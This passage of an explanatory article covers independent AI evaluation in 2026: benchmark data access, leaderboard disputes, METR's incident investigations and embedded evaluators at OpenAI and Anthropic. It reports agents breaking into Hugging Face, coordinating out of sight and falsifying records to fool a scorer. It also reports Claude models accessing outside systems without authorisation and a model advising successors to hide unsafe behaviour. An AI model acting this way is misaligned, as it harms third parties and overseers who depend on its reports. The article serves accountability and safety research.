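Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, admitting that it should have been more open with contributors and promising to disclose sponsors and data access in future. It said OpenAI had all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as a holdout set. Epoch may test any model on the problems but can't share them with others without OpenAI's written permission. An independent mathematician who wanted to audit the answers would therefore have needed permission from OpenAI, whose own models the benchmark ranks.

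OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to Digital Applied. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. An accurately reported score can still be hard to reproduce. OpenAI had announced two results for the smaller o3-mini, one of at most 10 percent and one of at least 25 percent. Epoch's run gave 11 percent, according to a comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and the commenter didn't know what the higher figure measured.

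Epoch later compared models' scores on problems OpenAI had seen with their scores on the rest. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had seen, its models should do better on them. The results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* don't show a clear advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the 53 whose solutions it lacked. On Tier 4, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had, solving 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 OpenAI had never seen. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

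The comparison is weak evidence against an unfair advantage, however, because the holdout sets are small. For Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is √(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53), or about 7.5 percentage points, so an advantage of less than about 15 points would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Epoch also made the comparison three months before it corrected the benchmark, and the faulty answers may have been spread unevenly between the two groups of problems.

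Some newer benchmarks don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 open problems for which the model has to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no solutions to leak, and the statements can be public. Epoch acknowledges that errors can occur when someone translates a problem into Lean, but outsiders can read the translation and object. The method doesn't extend easily to tasks such as repairing software, where the requirements are seldom precise enough to prove that a solution meets them.

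### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key either. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that large companies had an unfair advantage. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7 percent. A company with more of the visitors' questions can train its models to please those visitors. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models the site also ranks.

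The paper also reported that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to make public. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Votes collected after a model's public release should shrink that error if the company releases the variant whose score it published.

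LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could submit models for private testing. It saw little sense in publishing scores for models that nobody else could try, but agreed to revise how it selects models for comparison. Some weeks before the paper appeared, critics complained that the Llama 4 version on the site differed from the one Meta released. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised clearer rules for companies.

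### Why ARC Prize could publish on launch day

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The score compares how many moves a model needs with how many people needed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the foundation published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with one set-up and 99.9 percent with another.

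The two set-ups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, every company's model gets the same simple interface and has to write down anything it will need for later moves. The second, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize considers the first fairer for comparing companies and the second a better sign of what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

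OpenAI had argued for the second set-up five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI's staff read its attempts and noticed that the standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every move. They reran the public games with the two settings changed, and the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. In this case the company was checking the evaluator's work, which it could do because ARC Prize publishes some of its games.

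By September the games, the scoring method and the argument over set-ups already existed, and scoring needed no human graders. ARC Prize had also tested Astra before its public release. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. The 12 runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $359,000 in total. Another evaluator with a finished, automatically scored test could work as fast, but only if a company gave it early access to the model, as Epoch had with GPT-5.4.

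The speed was useful because OpenAI's own figures were changing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the draft launch post OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, while the published post gave 99.99 percent. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 percent as the result at the highest reasoning level and 99.9 percent as the result two levels lower. TNW also reports that Fortune found five altered figures in archived copies of the post. One was Astra's rate of false statements, which changed from 4.2 to 2 percent and later back to 4.2. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

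Many reports, including TNW's own, still wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that set-up. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result side by side, with labels.

### Public transcripts

ARC Prize also publishes replays of Astra's games, including the notes the model wrote to itself, so outsiders can see how it won or lost a game instead of relying on the score. OpenAI used ARC Prize's records of human players in a similar way and estimated that the average tester scored 48 percent. The foundation also says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which means that every game is solvable by people, not that a typical person would get a perfect score.

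*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) released one of the larger archives of logs from agents doing longer work, covering 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. With a language model's help, the researchers found agents that had searched the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task. Others can now check the same logs for problems the researchers missed.

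Full transcripts contain the questions, so they are harder to release when the questions are secret. Epoch offers a log viewer for FrontierMath but directs readers to the transcripts for the public problems. Some reasoning is unavailable even to people who have the questions. With the Provider Adapter, neither ARC Prize nor the public can read the reasoning that Astra carries from one move to the next, so they can't inspect everything behind the 99.9 percent score.

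## METR's investigations inside AI companies in 2026

In two studies in 2026, METR read the kind of model reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. In the first, which took about three months, four companies let METR test their internal models so it could judge what AI agents might do inside the companies. In the second, METR spent four weeks finding out how OpenAI's agents had come to attack another company.

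### A risk assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could do harm long before a model is released to the public, so METR assessed each company as a whole and did not tie the exercise to a product launch.

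The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. METR also asked for non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR ran its own tests on both internal and public models. It also drew on system cards, published research, and a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the AI agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

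METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, but had no right to approve METR's conclusions. All four companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. These terms were better than those for METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation a month later, which required OpenAI's approval.

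METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR published this on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended. It expected that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust in the coming months, so the reassuring part of the finding, on robustness, was the most likely to be out of date.

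The terms still favoured the companies in some ways. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after an unfavourable private report. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so it is hard to tell whose safeguards were weakest. METR discloses all of this and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

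### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another in a shared software repository. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible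 at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

METR concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The Decoder had earlier reported that they wanted to steal test solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to make a false success look real. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached the answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. Hugging Face's own logs could show what the agents did there, but probably not why they did it.

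### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate incidents like this one, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI. The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who worked under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July. After their draft reports raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days starting on 5 August and two more starting on 15 August.

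METR published its report on 26 August, 28 days after the agreement and 44 days after the end of the period it studied. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

The return visits gave the team much better evidence. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents knew about the attack and stayed out of it. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whatever they did there. The two sets overlap and contain about 1,300 transcripts in all. A report written after the two planned days would have been based on about a fifth of them. Until the third visit,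 the investigators also thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually the name of an agent.

To see what was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. METR concluded that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. If that figure comes directly from the sample, its standard error is about √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points.

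OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions.

| Question | What METR found | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 percent of the agents ran an internal research model, and about 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol | A few agents may have run other models; that the research model was not meant for production is OpenAI's statement |
| What were the agents' instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified weakness | Agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions |
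| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July; many runs ended on 12 July | METR reconstructed the times of individual actions and doesn't know why so many runs ended together |
| How did they reason? | They recognised that the attack was out of scope, but joined to help the group | METR relied on what the agents wrote and, to a large extent, on AI summaries of it |
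| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, and in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people | At least 7 percent of transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified, and METR may have missed subtler cases |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents | Some communication took place outside the records METR had |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | The agreed scope excluded the role of training |

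In its July post, METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six questions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which places part of the blame on a benchmark that others had designed. The agreement left out three topics METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

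OpenAI also chose the period METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and went on compromising its systems after 13 July. METR could not investigate either. The later break-in may have affected METR's evidence, because OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained control of part of the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the records in any way that matters, but it can't rule it out.

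### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens (roughly 3.75 million words). The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

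METR considers the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected any. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its records. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its descriptions of what the agents intended, because the counts depend less on judgement.

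The team could not question the research model that most of the agents ran, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth, and the company provided more data when METR asked for it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in public, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that it was worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

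### How long the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports took

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, and the dates directly measure the publication lag. The August report came out on August 14, according to the Japanese ITmedia news article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The table counts the February report's lag from the last day of that month, so the true lag may be up to four weeks longer.

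| What METR reviewed | Anthropic's report | METR's review | Lag | METR's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 Feb 2026 | 12 Mar 2026 | 29 days | Unredacted report and other materials |
| February risk report, on automated research | Feb 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 days | Included the report, the system card and METR's own measurements |
| August risk report, on misalignment | 14 Aug 2026 | 20 Oct 2026 | 67 days | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
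| August risk report, on automated research | 14 Aug 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 83 days | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |

The depth of these two METR reviews doesn't explain how long they took. METR (2026) published its sabotage review within a month, even though it had more than the public text to review. The October review took more than twice as long. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they used a single document. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed that review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, and this exchange may explain some of the delay.

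A late review can still expose a weak argument. In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, up to 17 percent of its staff could have disagreed, at the 95 percent confidence level. In May METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

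In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", ITmedia reports. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

The lag mattered more for the August section on automated research, because an early warning is most useful before the next model is trained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days after 15 July. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

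### More access, fewer details in public

The November review was part of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Individual productivity is different from model progress, but the employees' answers alone could easily have led someone to expect a much larger acceleration.

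METR had a great deal of evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers can examine little of it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but a second evaluator could still see them under the same confidentiality terms. For now, readers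 must rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, though they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

### The investigation of Anthropic's own incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On 9 September it reported a fourth and announced that METR would investigate all four. The incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

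Anthropic's terms are more generous than those for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

The investigation led Anthropic to find a fourth incident before METR published anything. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

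Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points partway through that incident's transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing with its task. It says it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly and should not have made such a strong claim based on the model's stated beliefs.

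METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model in the Hugging Face attack. METR based its explanation of why the agents joined in largely on what the agents wrote, as Anthropic had done in July, so the explanation could be wrong in the same way.

If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November unless the two sides extended them. As of 5 November, METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents. A letter published by the office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether it would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date.

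### Speed against depth

The Hugging Face report came out soon enough to be useful to lawmakers. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September, 35 days after the report came out. If METR had investigated for eight weeks from 29 July and again published ten days after its last visit, the report would have appeared on 3 October, three days after the testimony.

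METR's quick report contained little about how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's fixes would work, the questions that matter most for preventing another attack. METR calls its answers preliminary. One solution would be to publish a short report on what happened first and a longer study of the causes later, but the company would have to keep its records and the model available for the second. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident didn't trigger any mandatory report. METR also had no right to return without an invitation from OpenAI.

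### Free work and free credits

METR takes no payment from the companies, so it has no fee to lose by publishing a critical report. It also has other funding. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments in the previous six months. The $400,000 in credits it used at OpenAI is less than 0.6 percent of that sum. However, those credits cover only one investigation, and METR's *Featured Research* discloses that METR also uses tokens from companies in its research and engineering.

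METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, but it would have depended on OpenAI almost as much. Only OpenAI could provide the transcripts and raise the limit on how fast METR could use its model, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The threat of losing access therefore influences METR more than the value of the credits does. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested and was one reason it let them withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without public notice.

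METR's terms for disclosing redactions improved during the year. In the spring, it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant. For the November assessment, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence.

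## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR carried out each of its 2026 investigations by invitation and on questions agreed for that investigation. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors a longer-term place inside their companies. An embedded assessor can follow a model through training and internal use instead of receiving it shortly before release.

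### The September promises

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, with embedded assessors as the first step. He said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the same day that his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

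Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough. First, a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by tampering with its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and testing the model alone can't reveal that. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a research model that OpenAI says it never meant for production, so a test before public release would have missed it.

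"Employee-like" is a loose standard, since few employees of an AI company can see everything. It suggests at least that an assessor can read code, search internal documents and ask a colleague about something odd without negotiating each step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned on 30 September that the assessments might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making development decisions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out the evaluators' own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

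### The October talks over publication

In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. These questions soon became contentious with other evaluators too.

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that assessors would take what they learned to a rival. These people said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

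Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

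Neither reply is a complete denial. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve new evaluators' reports, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said about editorial control. Faculty may well count as new, though Anthropic didn't name the firms it meant. OpenAI's reply is closer to its September principle, but under its 2025 contract excerpts, evaluators had to submit any publication for written approval. Reuters also saw a contract that lets a company block an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

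A company with a right of approval can block an entire report, while a company with only a right to redact can remove just the confidential parts. Redactions can still remove the most important evidence, because the facts needed to judge a risk may also be trade secrets. This happened with METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research, and METR struggled even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

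A company can also influence a report by commenting on it. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, though they stood by the findings. A rule about redactions would not cover such changes. Publishing the company's comments, with confidential details removed, alongside the report would let readers judge them.

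To prevent leaks, the companies also discussed having employees watch the assessors as they worked, and barring an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could send different people to each company if this bar applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders would lose one of the few bodies able to compare the two.

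### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

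METR's six team members received company hardware and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's promise is more precise than Altman's phrase because it compares METR's access with that of a particular team.

The Japanese report adds that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers may therefore see a conclusion without the evidence for it.

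Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that work on the heavily redacted November assessment began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them, ETV Bharat reports. If Anthropic redacts the embedded team's reports as heavily, METR will know much more about Anthropic's models, but outsiders will be able to check little more than before.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Tests by embedded assessors are hard to repeat because they use models and records that nobody outside the companies can obtain. Even a second team inside Anthropic could repeat them only if the company kept the data and model versions the first team used.

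### A summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood had already tried a form of embedded evaluation at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reports that each sent one researcher, and that the two had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

These precautions resemble the escorted visits and controlled environments that security researchers recommend for deep access. They make code harder to copy, but an escort can see which questions interest the assessors, and employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague.

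The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including in its monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the information was at least 93 days old by then, and OpenAI had been expanding the system in the meantime. OpenAI could act on the findings much sooner, and it makes sense to fix security holes before publishing them. By comparison, METR and Redwood published their longer Hugging Face report ten days after their last visit to OpenAI.

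OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In the week of 28 September, while the companies were negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

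OpenAI says the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. It first told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed violations of company policy. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October OpenAI added that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but it gave no details of the breach. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

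The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and didn't tell him what he had said wrong or when. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

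Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the open letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that the remaining staff would learn from the dismissals that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

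The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers may never have received a written reason they could quote. Both accounts suggest that contact with outside safety organisations played a part, but OpenAI told the Journal that the misconduct went further.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its staff have reason to be more careful about what they tell an embedded assessor. Clear written rules on what staff may share would make them less afraid to talk and make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken the rules.

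The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and five weeks later it chose METR as one of them.

### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It linked the agreements to the White House accord it had signed in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise.

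The table compares the four agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Most of the OpenAI terms come from Apollo's account, Mother Jones, and OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A dash means these sources don't give the term.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
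|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in principle | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Risk assessment |
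| Data and models | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Approved models and safety documents | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's risk team |
| Staff | Approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | – | – | Researchers approved in advance | – |
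| Duration | Four months, six people | – | – | – | No end date given, six people |
| Payment | – | – | None, under METR's policy | – | None, under METR's policy |
| Redaction | Confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Confidential material | Certain sensitive findings |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Findings after redaction | Findings after redaction | Risk assessments, with no company veto |

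METR may be able to use its new assignment to establish the role of training, which it had to leave open in August because OpenAI had excluded the topic from the Hugging Face investigation. METR can now sample checkpoints and transcripts from a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If an unwanted behaviour is absent from early checkpoints and common in later ones, METR can look for the rewards that encouraged it.

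Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. But the arrangement covers only one run, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it was narrower than METR's October proposal, according to Mother Jones. METR had written that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

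Transluce's task is closer to a review of test design. It checks what behaviour OpenAI's existing tests miss, which could help OpenAI correct a test before publishing its results.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of any of the agreements. Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert alignment or controls, either their own or their successors'. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already published a related finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had begun leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

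Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
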